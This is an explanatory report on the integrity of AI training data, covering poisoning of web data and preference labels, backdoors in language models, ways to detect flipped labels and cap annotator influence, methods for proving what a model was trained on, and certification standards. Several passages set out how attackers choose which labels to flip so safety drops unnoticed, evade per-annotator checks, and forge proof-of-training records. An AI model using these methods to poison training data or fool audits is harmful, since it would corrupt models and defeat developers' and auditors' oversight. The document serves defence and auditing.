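An attacker who can write 250 documents still has to get them into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In a simulation, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the pages carrying them then passed a developer's usual filters. The overall share is

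0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent of pages. Wikipedia, which earlier researchers had treated as a target, supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in a large public training collection called Dolma 3. The 0.13 percent is probably too high for a real campaign, because it counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker. Many sites require an account or remove spam.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the bias, but later training on clean conversations removed most of it. About 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million weights, and less than 15 percent in the larger ones.

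Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models retaining more of the backdoor. This may be because ordinary training can weaken a general bias but rarely changes a rule that applies only when a trigger appears. The largest model in either study had 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so it would be unwise to assume that either trend holds for commercial chatbots.

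Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the cruder attacks, such as gibberish, but left about two thirds of the false claims in place.

A $60 attack using expired web addresses could alter 0.01 percent of the image dataset LAION-400M, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). That is roughly 40,000 of its 400 million pictures.

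A developer can protect itself against later changes to web data by saving each item with its hash and the date when it first downloads it, then training every later model from that copy. Checking the first download against the list compiler's own hashes catches changes made since the compiler hashed the items, but it also rejects a picture that the owner has only resized. Hashes cannot reveal planted text, such as a poisoned comment, that was already on the page when someone first hashed it. An investigator who later learns of a suspicious phrase can still search the saved copy for every page that contained it.

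### How few preference labels are enough

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that poisoned human feedback could plant a backdoor in a chatbot. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues studied the effect of adding false comparisons to preference data, and *RLHFPoison* showed that an attack could also succeed by changing only the labels.

The experiment closest to the running example is in *SAFER*, by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026). They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 comparisons, then reversed some of the labels and trained again. In the table, "chosen" labels are those that contributed most to the model's preference for safe answers.

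| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 1B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, at random | 93.2 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 90.2 |
| 0.5%, chosen | 83.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| 5%, chosen | 71.8 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 510 deliberately chosen labels lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points and the larger model's by 8. Reversing the same number at random made no clear difference. The smaller model's score rose slightly, so changes of about a point are probably noise. Reversing the chosen labels hardly changed chat scores, so a developer who tested only general chat quality would have missed the drop in safety.

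The attacker in this experiment could analyse the whole dataset and change any label in it, which an annotator cannot do. If a vendor hands out the 102,000 comparisons at random, someone who labels 1,000 of them will receive only about five of the 510 most damaging ones. They could still reverse the labels on the most damaging comparisons they receive, and the harm would presumably fall somewhere between the random and chosen rows.

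The numbers of reversed labels in such experiments are not the minimum an attacker would need. Kusaka and colleagues show that different sets of reversed labels can produce the same reward model, so an attacker can often rework a known attack to reverse fewer. The reduction is largest when the dataset has far more comparisons than the reward model has features for scoring them.

There is also a number of flips below which an attack must fail. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derive one in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the chatbot already behaved as the attacker wanted. The honest comparisons would then pull it away from that behaviour with some total strength G. Each reversed label can offset at most 2β of this pull, where β is a training setting,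 so

number of flips ≥ G / (2β).

If G is 500 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 2,500 flips, which is more than two annotators with 1,000 labels each could make. The attack might need more than 2,500 flips, and the proof covers only a much simpler kind of model than a real chatbot. A developer could use the formula to compare how exposed different datasets are, but not to declare one safe.

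Adding false comparisons appears to be harder than reversing existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses such attacks, and Yang and colleagues take its analysis to mean that the number of additions must grow in proportion to the dataset. This is compatible with the 250-document result, because a backdoor relies on a trigger that clean data lacks, while an attacker changing a chatbot's general preferences has to outweigh all the honest comparisons on the same subject.

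### What a random sample can find

If a share s of the items has been altered, a reviewer who reads n items at random sees none of the altered ones with probability (1 − s)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs to read about 3 / s items.

With 250 altered documents among 10 million, s is 0.000025 and the reviewer must read about 120,000 documents. At two minutes each, this takes about 4,000 hours. The reviewer also has to recognise the altered document, which may look like ordinary prose.

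Reversed labels are more likely to turn up in a sample but harder to recognise. If someone has flipped 500 of the 100,000 comparisons in the running example, a sample of 600 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one and will contain three on average. But if honest annotators get 10 percent of labels wrong, the sample will also contain about 60 honest errors, which are indistinguishable from the flipped labels.

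The overall error rate is little help in detecting the flips. The 500 flips raise it only from 10 to 10.4 percent, since a few of them correct wrong labels. Measuring the rate to within 0.4 percentage points would take nearly 18,000 reviews, and the developer would also need to know what the rate would have been without tampering.

Automatic detectors have done little better than random selection in at least one test. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that detectors based on unusual reward scores caught at most 8.6 percent of poisoned comparisons when set to flag 5 percent of clean ones. At those rates, if 500 of 100,000 comparisons had been deliberately flipped, a detector would flag about 5,000 comparisons and catch only 43 of the flips. Fewer than one in 100 flagged comparisons would be a deliberate flip, compared with one in 200 comparisons picked at random. The test used data for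 image generators, so the rates may differ for text.

### Limiting one annotator's influence

Detection is much more likely if the developer checks each annotator's error rate instead of single labels. Suppose one annotator made all 500 flips, scattered across their 1,000 comparisons. On 20 gold items, they would make about 10 errors, while an honest colleague would make about 2. If the developer investigated anyone with seven or more errors, it would catch the culprit 94 percent of the time. It would also have about a one in five chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 99 honest annotators, which is tolerable if the next step is a conversation and not a dismissal.

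Checking annotators against gold items fails if an annotator reverses labels on only one subject. Suppose 5,000 of the comparisons are about medicines, and annotators choose their own tasks. One annotator could reverse the labels on 500 of these comparisons and label everything else honestly. If only one of the 20 gold items is about medicines, this annotator will get about three gold items wrong and look normal.

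Random assignment makes it much harder for one annotator to corrupt many labels on the same subject. Each annotator would receive about 50 medical comparisons, so reversing 500 would take ten people working together. Random assignment helps less when a subject needs experts. If only ten doctors are qualified to label the medical comparisons, each gets 500 of them even with random assignment.

The developer should also compare annotators' labels separately for each subject. Suppose 10,000 pairs each get a second label from another of the 100 annotators. Each person then shares about 200 pairs with colleagues, and about 10 of these concern medicines. If honest annotators disagree 20 percent of the time, an honest person will differ from colleagues on about 2 of the 10, and someone who reverses every medical label will differ on about 8.

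Investigating anyone with six or more disagreements would catch the culprit 97 percent of the time. However, checking 100 people on 20 subjects means 2,000 comparisons, and about 13 would be false alarms. The developer can resolve these by having other people relabel 20 more pairs for each person flagged. An honest annotator should differ on about 4 of the 20 and the culprit on about 16. The relabeling takes fewer than 300 extra labels.

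The developer can limit the damage if these checks fail by capping each person's share of the labels on any subject at, say, 2 percent. The cap has to apply to people rather than accounts, since one person may control several accounts. For subjects with few experts, the developer can buy three labels per pair and take the majority. If one annotator is corrupt and the other two are each right 90 percent of the time, those two disagree on 18 percent of pairs, and the corrupt annotator's label decides the result only on those pairs. Someone who reverses 500 labels would therefore change about 90 results. Buying three labels for each of the 5,000 medical pairs would add 10 percent to the labelling order.

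The experimental support for these limits is indirect. Shi and colleagues found that flipped labels do far less harm when the attacker cannot choose which ones to flip, but they did not test caps or random assignment. The calculations also assume that honest annotators make mistakes independently and that the culprits do not coordinate. As with a label audit, a developer can test these checks on a copy of the data, here by reversing one annotator's labels on one subject. Repeating this for 50 annotators would give a reasonable estimate of how often the checks catch this kind of corruption.

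### Training that tolerates bad labels

Another option is to limit the effect of flipped labels that get through. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes scoring each comparison by how much harm reversing its label could do, then dropping the highest-scoring comparisons or giving them less weight. The score depends on the two answers, not the label, so reversing the label does not change it.

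They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels reversed, and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attack reversed the labels of exactly the highest-scoring comparisons, dropping those comparisons cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a more carefully targeted attack, the distance fell only from 0.130 to 0.118.

The method also discards good data, which in tests with fewer flips could do more harm than the attack. The developer has to guess the maximum number of flips in advance, and the main experiments used very simple models. For an order in which perhaps 0.5 percent of labels are bad, limits on each annotator look like a better use of money.

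### Testing the trained model

Tests of the finished model can reveal damage that the data checks missed. A drop of 8 or 9 points on safety, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, is large enough to notice if the developer tests each subject separately. The test labels must come from people who did not label the training data, or the same annotator could corrupt both sets.

Backdoors are much harder to find by testing the model because the tester would have to come across the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights scored 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. On matching prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models took the harmful action in at most 0.06 percent of attempts.

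More training can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found it, but the results vary. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on examples of the opposite behaviour. With at least 100 examples, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30 percent, and a similar exercise brought it almost to zero in a smaller model. But writing such examples requires knowing or guessing the hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues used ordinary clean training, as a developer with no suspicions would, and the backdoor survived.

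### Laboratory results and real incidents

All of these results come from researchers who poisoned their own data. Graf and colleagues simulated the planted comments instead of posting them, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The experiments show that small changes can work under favourable conditions, but they do not measure how often anyone attempts such attacks.

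Some real incidents come close to deliberate corruption of labels. An intern sabotaged ByteDance's models, which shows that insiders do sometimes turn against their employer, but that case did not involve bought labels. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM stole passwords that could be used to alter data, but the theft is not evidence that anyone altered any. A lack of complaints from a developer's own staff is not very reassuring, because 500 flipped labels among 100,000 can easily pass for ordinary error.

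Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It also says that attackers' main obstacle was already access to the training data, rather than producing enough material. Access is much easier to get in a labelling project, because the vendor gives it to annotators as part of the job. The defender can benefit from acting second only if it has kept the raw labels and knows who gave each one.

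## Proving that a model was trained on the recorded inputs

A developer can keep perfect records of one dataset and train on another. In the running example, it could sign and document the file of 100,000 comparisons, then train its reward model on a second file that includes 20,000 comparisons taken from a competitor. The hashes and signatures on the first file would still be valid, because they don't depend on which file the training program opened. An auditor who wants to know what the model was trained on needs evidence about the training run.

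### Why rerunning the training seldom helps

The obvious check is to train again on the recorded data and compare the results. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which the developer puts hashes of the data and settings for the whole run into a Merkle tree and signs the final hash, so an auditor can later redo the steps. The scheme assumes training is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce exactly the same weights.

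Large training runs usually aren't exactly reproducible, because rounding differences build up. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a new driver or operating system version can also change the arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions systems that remove this variation so that several providers can run the same job and compare results. That works if at least one provider is honest, but it multiplies the cost.

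The computing power needed would be an obstacle even if every rerun matched. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government checking every run this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The developer would also have to hand over its data, weights and settings, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers unlikely.

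### Saved checkpoints and partial reruns

A cheaper option is to rerun only parts of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this as a way to settle who owns a model, since a thief would have the final weights but not their history. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples each step used, and signatures of those examples. The verifier loads the checkpoint from step t, repeats the next k steps, and accepts them if

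d(W, W′) < δ,

where W is the developer's next checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, d is the distance between them and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that hardware causes but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged history will contain sudden jumps.

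A forger can exploit both the tolerance and the partial checking. One published attack draws a straight line from some starting point to the stolen weights and places checkpoints along it, so close together that each gap is far below δ. The forger then adjusts the training examples until training on them barely moves the weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this works only with loose settings, such as a tolerance of 10 percent after 100 steps. But the team, which included several inventors of proof-of-learning, also built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They showed that a forger can steer the verifier towards chosen steps, for example by making a few genuine steps very large and faking the rest.

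Forgery can undermine claims about training data as well as claims about ownership. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery can make the same model appear both to have been trained on certain examples and not to have been trained on them. An auditor checking whether a model was trained on the competitor's 20,000 comparisons could then see a plausible training history that omits them.

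Choi and colleagues adapted the method to prove which data a developer used. Their main defence makes the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data. The developer hashes every example, combines those hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one label changes the whole order, so a forger can't choose examples or arrange them to steer training towards weights it already has.

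Another test needs no retraining. A language model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. The verifier can measure the model's error on 1 percent of the examples at successive checkpoints and check whether the improvement comes just after the recorded training on those examples. The new checks add about 1.3 percent to the computation used in the original training, not counting any reruns. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the test detected a developer skipping as little as 5 percent of the data in a segment.

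The test cannot find extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Rerunning a segment can reveal an addition, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected and that their method cannot yet detect planted backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance. In the running example, it could cover the training of the reward model but not the later stage in which the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores.

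*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that is better at detecting added data. It computes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, links the fingerprints in a signed chain, and replays a random 1 percent of steps while training continues. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, this added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. The system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty when the amounts were those that earlier research suggests are enough to poison a model.

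Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. If only n steps are dishonest, the chance that the system replays at least one is

1 − 0.99^n.

The chance of detection is 95 percent if 300 steps were altered but less than 10 percent if only 10 were. Training on the 100,000 comparisons in batches of 100 takes 1,000 steps, so a developer could hide extra comparisons in 10 of them and probably go undetected. Replaying 26 percent of the steps is practical for a job this small and would raise the chance of detection to 95 percent.

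The system also depends on a signing program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, because the developer controls the machine and has a reason to cheat. They describe a version that uses a cryptographic proof instead, but they built the disguised program because it is faster.

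### A platform that runs the training

Another approach is to have someone other than the developer run the training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform where a developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto statement and a bill of materials. The developer cannot run its own code there because that code could falsify the record. A verifier checks the signature with the platform's public key and compares the hashes with the files.

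Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job on a computer with one consumer graphics card. This was 3 percent of the time for the shortest job and 0.2 percent for the longest, which ran for almost four minutes. Recording time was similar across jobs partly because longer training does not make the files bigger. Larger models would take longer to hash, but also far longer to train.

The larger drawback is that developers have less freedom in how they train models. The prototype supports only TensorFlow, a software library for building models, and only classification and numerical prediction from tables or images. Its operators would have to extend it before it could train a reward model on text. A company is also unlikely to upload its most valuable model to an outside platform. It could give the job to a separate internal team instead, but an outside auditor would then have to trust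 the company again.

Everyone who relies on the record has to trust the platform's operator. The prototype signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could sign false records for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. That would address doubts about the operator's honesty but not about the security of its computers.

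### Hardware that vouches for its software

A developer can keep the training on its own premises if the auditor trusts the chips. Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The auditor checks this signature and compares the hash with that of an approved training program. If the approved program also hashes the dataset while reading it and includes this hash in the signed statement, the auditor also learns which data the program used.

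Vandendriessche and colleagues review three research systems based on secure hardware. Atlas records a model's training and later use in a public log, with protection from Intel chips. Laminator produces signed cards that describe a model's training and properties. AICert uses a different security chip, which records the software a machine started with. AICert also links the settings, dataset hashes and final weights. It supports fine-tuning in one fixed software package and gives only a coarse view of what happens while the program runs.

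There are few good figures for how much a protected environment slows training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one added 3 to 6 percent to running time. But that environment protected mainly the software that selects the data and enforces the settings, and the training calculations ran outside it. The figure therefore does not show how much longer it would take to train a whole model under protection.

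The verifier has to trust the chipmaker and the chip's design, but Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's protected environments. The verifier has to trust the approved program just as much, because the chip will sign the record even if a bug makes the program load the wrong file after hashing the right one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. For training, those numbers can include the data, the weights and every intermediate result. The developer first commits to them with a short fingerprint, then expresses each training step as equations that hold only if the step was correct.

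The verifier can check the arithmetic without redoing it. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a developer that started with a false total has almost no chance of answering all of them consistently. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

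In the system that Akgül and colleagues propose, the developer publishes separate hashes before training for the dataset, the starting model and the training rules. Each training step has a proof that its examples came from the hashed dataset and that the update followed the rules. The system then combines these proofs into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than 0.2 seconds. It can also enforce quotas, so the developer could prove, without revealing the labels, that no annotator code supplied more than 2 percent of the labels on medicines.

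Producing the proofs took 16.8 seconds per step for a small set of adapter weights and 31.2 seconds for a larger one. At the main experiments' batch size of 64 examples, the 100,000 comparisons would take 1,563 steps and 7 to 14 hours of proving, or perhaps twice that because each comparison contains two answers. Akgül and colleagues explain how to adapt the system to preference training but report no results for it. Their rounded arithmetic made the trained models slightly worse at predicting text.

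They never state the size of the underlying model, so their speeds are hard to compare with anyone else's. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which also proves the training of adapters, is easier to judge. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Even so, this is a big improvement. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving deep learning training, took just under a second per update for a network with only 10 million weights, according to Liu and Sharma. The remaining overhead comes partly from the size of the numbers. AI chips are fast because they use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The developer must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of adapter training on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes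 about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

The verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not a platform or chipmaker. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure still has to be public, because the verifier needs to know which calculation the proof is about. Many companies treat that procedure as a trade secret.

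*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the computation needed to prove training by proving a model's performance instead. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test examples, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations measured in the paper took 131 seconds to prove, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. An auditor could use this method to confirm that a reward model agrees with 500 freshly labelled comparisons, but not to establish which comparisons the model was trained on.

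### How far this is from leading models

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is roughly 500 times as many as the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests and 77 times as many as the largest in the VeriLoRA figures, which cover only adapters. Cesarano and Monperrus write that hardware attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. None of these systems has therefore been shown to be capable of verifying the full training of a leading model.

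Smaller training jobs are a more realistic place to start. For example, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 has a version with 8 billion weights. Training only an adapter on a model of that size would be within the range of published zero-knowledge experiments.

### Committing to the 100,000 comparisons

The developer can already create a dated record of its inputs before training, with almost no effort. On 1 June, it computes the Merkle tree for the 100,000 comparisons and sends the final hash to the auditor, along with hashes of the training script and the starting model. The auditor records the date. The developer then trains the reward model, and in September the auditor asks to see the data.

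| What the developer did | Does the commitment expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected 50 bad labels in August and showed the auditor the new file | Yes, the final hash differs | Nothing else is needed |
| Trained on a completely different file | No | Any of the four methods, if it covers the whole run |
| Left out 20,000 of the comparisons | No | Testing whether the model improved on those rows when it should have |
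| Added secret comparisons in 10 of the 1,000 steps | No | A proof of every step; random reruns could easily miss it |
| Started from a model already trained on secret comparisons | No, the hash only identifies that model | Evidence about the starting model's own training |
| Committed to five files and showed the auditor the cleanest | Only if the auditor knows about all five | A rule that each training run has one registered commitment |
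| Trained on 1,000 labels that a bribed annotator had reversed before 1 June | No | Checks on the labels themselves |

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could train a model on private data first and on the declared data afterwards, and suggests testing whether the starting weights look random. This test works for a model built from scratch but not for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model whose weights should not look random. An auditor of a fine-tuned model therefore needs separate evidence of where the starting weights came from.

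The commitment is still worth making, because it stops the developer from changing the data after a complaint. It also gives every other method a fixed dataset to refer to. Without a commitment, a developer could finish training and then look for a harmless dataset that seems to explain the result.

### Valid proofs of training on bad data

A proof of training, like a signature, covers whatever rows the developer committed to, including any labels a bribed annotator reversed. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their platform, which checks that a dataset has the right format but not whether someone has poisoned it.

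Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check whether a particular example went into a model. Once somebody discovers the bribe, a developer with such records for all its models could quickly find the ones that learned from the bad labels, which nobody could do for the models trained on LAION-5B.

The auditor also has to check that the committed rows came from the vendor, because a proof could truthfully show that a model learned from 100,000 committed rows even if none of them did. To check this, the auditor should get the hash of the original delivery directly from the vendor and rerun the developer's filtering script on the delivered file. If the output matches the commitment, the records link the vendor's file to the training run.

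Cesarano and Monperrus observe that signed records move trust from the file to whoever signs for it. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the signing key and who else could have run code on those machines. If the developer's engineers hold the key and could have run code there, the signature adds little assurance beyond the developer's word.

A proof of training applies to one file of weights, and customers usually can't see which file a chatbot is running on. Showing that an answer came from a particular model requires a separate proof, which is slow to produce. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes.

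| Method | What the verifier checks | Largest test reported | Reported cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and partial reruns | A sample of training steps | 2.02 billion weights (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more training time | That the sample includes any dishonest steps; in this system, also a signing program on the developer's machine |
| Controlled platform | The platform's signature and the file hashes | Small jobs on one consumer graphics card (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | About 0.4 seconds per job | The platform's operator, security and signing key |
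| Protected hardware | The chip's signature and the hash of the training program | None at the scale of leading models (Cesarano and Monperrus) | 3–6% more time with only part of the software protected (Akgül and colleagues) | The chipmaker, the chip's design and the approved program |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof covering each step | 13 billion weights, adapters only (*VeriLoRA*) | About 1,000 times the duration of each step | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

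## Certifying code, data and labelling

Few customers can replay a training run or relabel a sample of comparisons, so most ask for a certificate and trust that somebody competent has done the checking. How much they should trust the certificate depends on the standard it applies, the evidence behind it, who did the assessment, what it covers and when it expires.

### How certification works

Suppose the labelling vendor wants a certificate to show buyers. It picks a standard, which is a published list of requirements, and gathers evidence that it meets each one, such as written procedures, training records and logs. It then hires an assessor, who reads the documents, interviews staff and tests a sample of the records. In formal schemes, an accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent and independent. If the assessor finds no serious failings, they issue a certificate that states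 its scope, such as "text labelling at the Nairobi office", and its expiry date. Certificates for international management standards normally last three years, with a lighter check each year.

An honestly issued certificate can still be of little use. If a vendor hired to label 100,000 comparisons passes 60,000 of them to an outsourcing firm, a certificate for the vendor's Nairobi office does not cover those 60,000 labels. An assessor who tests 30 records also has a more than even chance of missing a fault that affects 2 percent of all records.

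Buyers also need to know whether a certificate covers an organisation, a dataset or a model. A certificate for a vendor's management shows that the vendor has a procedure for finding and correcting bad labels and follows it. The vendor could deliver a batch with 20 percent of its labels wrong and keep the certificate, provided it then investigated the batch as the procedure requires. A certificate for a dataset would cover one file, identified by its hash, and would lapse if anyone changed the file. A certificate for a model would need further evidence, either test results for the model or proof that the developer trained it on the certified file.

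The established schemes mostly certify organisations. This is efficient because one audit serves all of a vendor's customers, and procedures change less often than data. But buyers still have to check a certified vendor's labels.

### Standards for managing data and securing code

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and assessors can certify organisations against it. Its controls cover acquiring data, setting quality requirements, recording provenance and preparing data for use, which includes labelling. The organisation decides what quality it needs, so a vendor could set a target of 80 percent correct labels, document it, meet it and pass.

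ISO/IEC 5259 is a family of standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 2 lists characteristics to measure, including representativeness, balance and auditability (Natale, 2024). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. Part 4 deals most directly with labelling. BSI's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* reproduces its scope, which includes common organisational approaches to labelling training data and applies to organisations of any type or size, so the developer and the vendor could both use it. Because Part 4 offers general approaches and guidance, a buyer who wants a pass-or-fail test has to write one into the contract, for example by specifying the share of labels that a second person must check.

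The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers who follow it must keep an audit trail covering their models, datasets and prompts, use secure supply-chain processes for their software, and release hashes for any model components they share. They must also document how they obtained public training data, because they may discover only after training that someone had poisoned it. The code only recommends that they record the address of each scraped page and the date they collected it.

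The code covers purchased labels in less detail. It recommends that a developer's documentation list the sources of its training data, including human feedback, so the documentation should at least mention the 100,000 comparisons. A developer that works with an outside provider must also carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the code. But because the code is about security, a developer could follow all of it and still use a dataset with many unintentional errors.

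The government wrote the code of practice as the basis for a global standard, which ETSI, a European standards body, published as TS 104 223 in 2025. For software code alone, the SLSA levels still specify more precisely what a build system must do.

### ETSI's 18 metrics

ETSI has also tried to put numbers on data quality. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), dated May and announced in September, defines 18 metrics with formulas. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* sorts them into four groups: basics such as completeness and accuracy, usability, fairness and privacy. One of the 18 is label quality:

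label accuracy = correct labels / labels assessed × 100%.

A label is correct if it matches a gold standard that experts have validated. ETSI's example has ten labels from a dataset for self-driving cars, each with a box drawn around an object and a name for it. The name must match the gold standard, and the box must overlap the gold standard's box by at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two labels have the wrong name, and a third has the right name but an overlap of 0.88. The other seven are correct, so the score is 70 percent.

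In the running example, reviewers accepted 360 of the 400 sampled comparisons, which gives a label accuracy of 90 percent. The formula has no margin of error and does not allow for reviewers' mistakes. It also does not specify which labels to assess, and ETSI's case study shows why that matters. The team scored a US census dataset in which people are labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They checked the 153 people whose capital gains alone exceeded $50,000, found that all of them had the "more than $50,000" label, and reported 100 percent accuracy. Those people are the easiest to label and make up about 0.5 percent of the 32,561 records.

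Traceability is the share of critical data items with a complete documented history. In ETSI's example, a bank has five critical data items, but one lacks six months of its change log and another depends on an undocumented proprietary calculation, so the score is 60 percent. The score measures only whether documentation exists, so a vendor that invented an annotator for every label would get 100 percent.

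Buyers should also check how each metric is defined. ETSI calculates "integrity" as the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency, and gave a set of simulated aircraft-engine readings 100 percent on all three. It counted the readings as accurate because they fell within a physically valid range. Someone could have swapped readings between two engines without lowering the score, so a high integrity score is not evidence that the data is unaltered.

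ETSI acknowledges that measuring accuracy often requires a source of truth that public datasets lack. It presents the metrics as a way for data owners to check and report on their own data, and recommends turning them into a formal specification with standard tests. The working group has built an open-source scoring tool, but the tool cannot supply the source of truth, so a person still has to decide, for example, which of two chatbot answers is better.

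### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, to manage training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes where the data came from, how it was collected, and how it was prepared, including annotation, labelling and cleaning. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

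Article 10 could cover the 100,000 comparisons if the developer used them to train a system for ranking job applicants. Using them to train a general-purpose chatbot would not by itself bring them under the article, but the chatbot's developer would have to publish the summary of training content that the EU requires. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate. A provider with 5 percent of its labels wrong would have to argue that further checking was not reasonably possible, and an assessor would have to decide whether to agree.

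Technical standards are meant to make such decisions easier. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies can have the standards first. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the standards to be listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. For EN 18286, these requirements concern the provider's organisation. For example, the Act requires a quality management system to include procedures for labelling, but a provider with good procedures can still have a bad dataset.

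The standard for datasets, prEN 18284, is further behind. In July 2026 the draft was with the European Commission, and Danish Standards expected public consultation to open in September, followed by comments and a vote. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes requirements for creating and managing datasets, and metrics for correctness, completeness, relevance and representativeness. A metric gives assessors a common way to measure wrong labels, but a provider will still need a threshold. A separate European technical report on data governance already exists, and iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* lists certification bodies and auditors among its intended readers.

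### The Delve affair

All of these schemes assume that the assessor actually carries out the assessment. A dispute over the compliance start-up Delve shows how a certificate loses value when buyers can no longer assume this.

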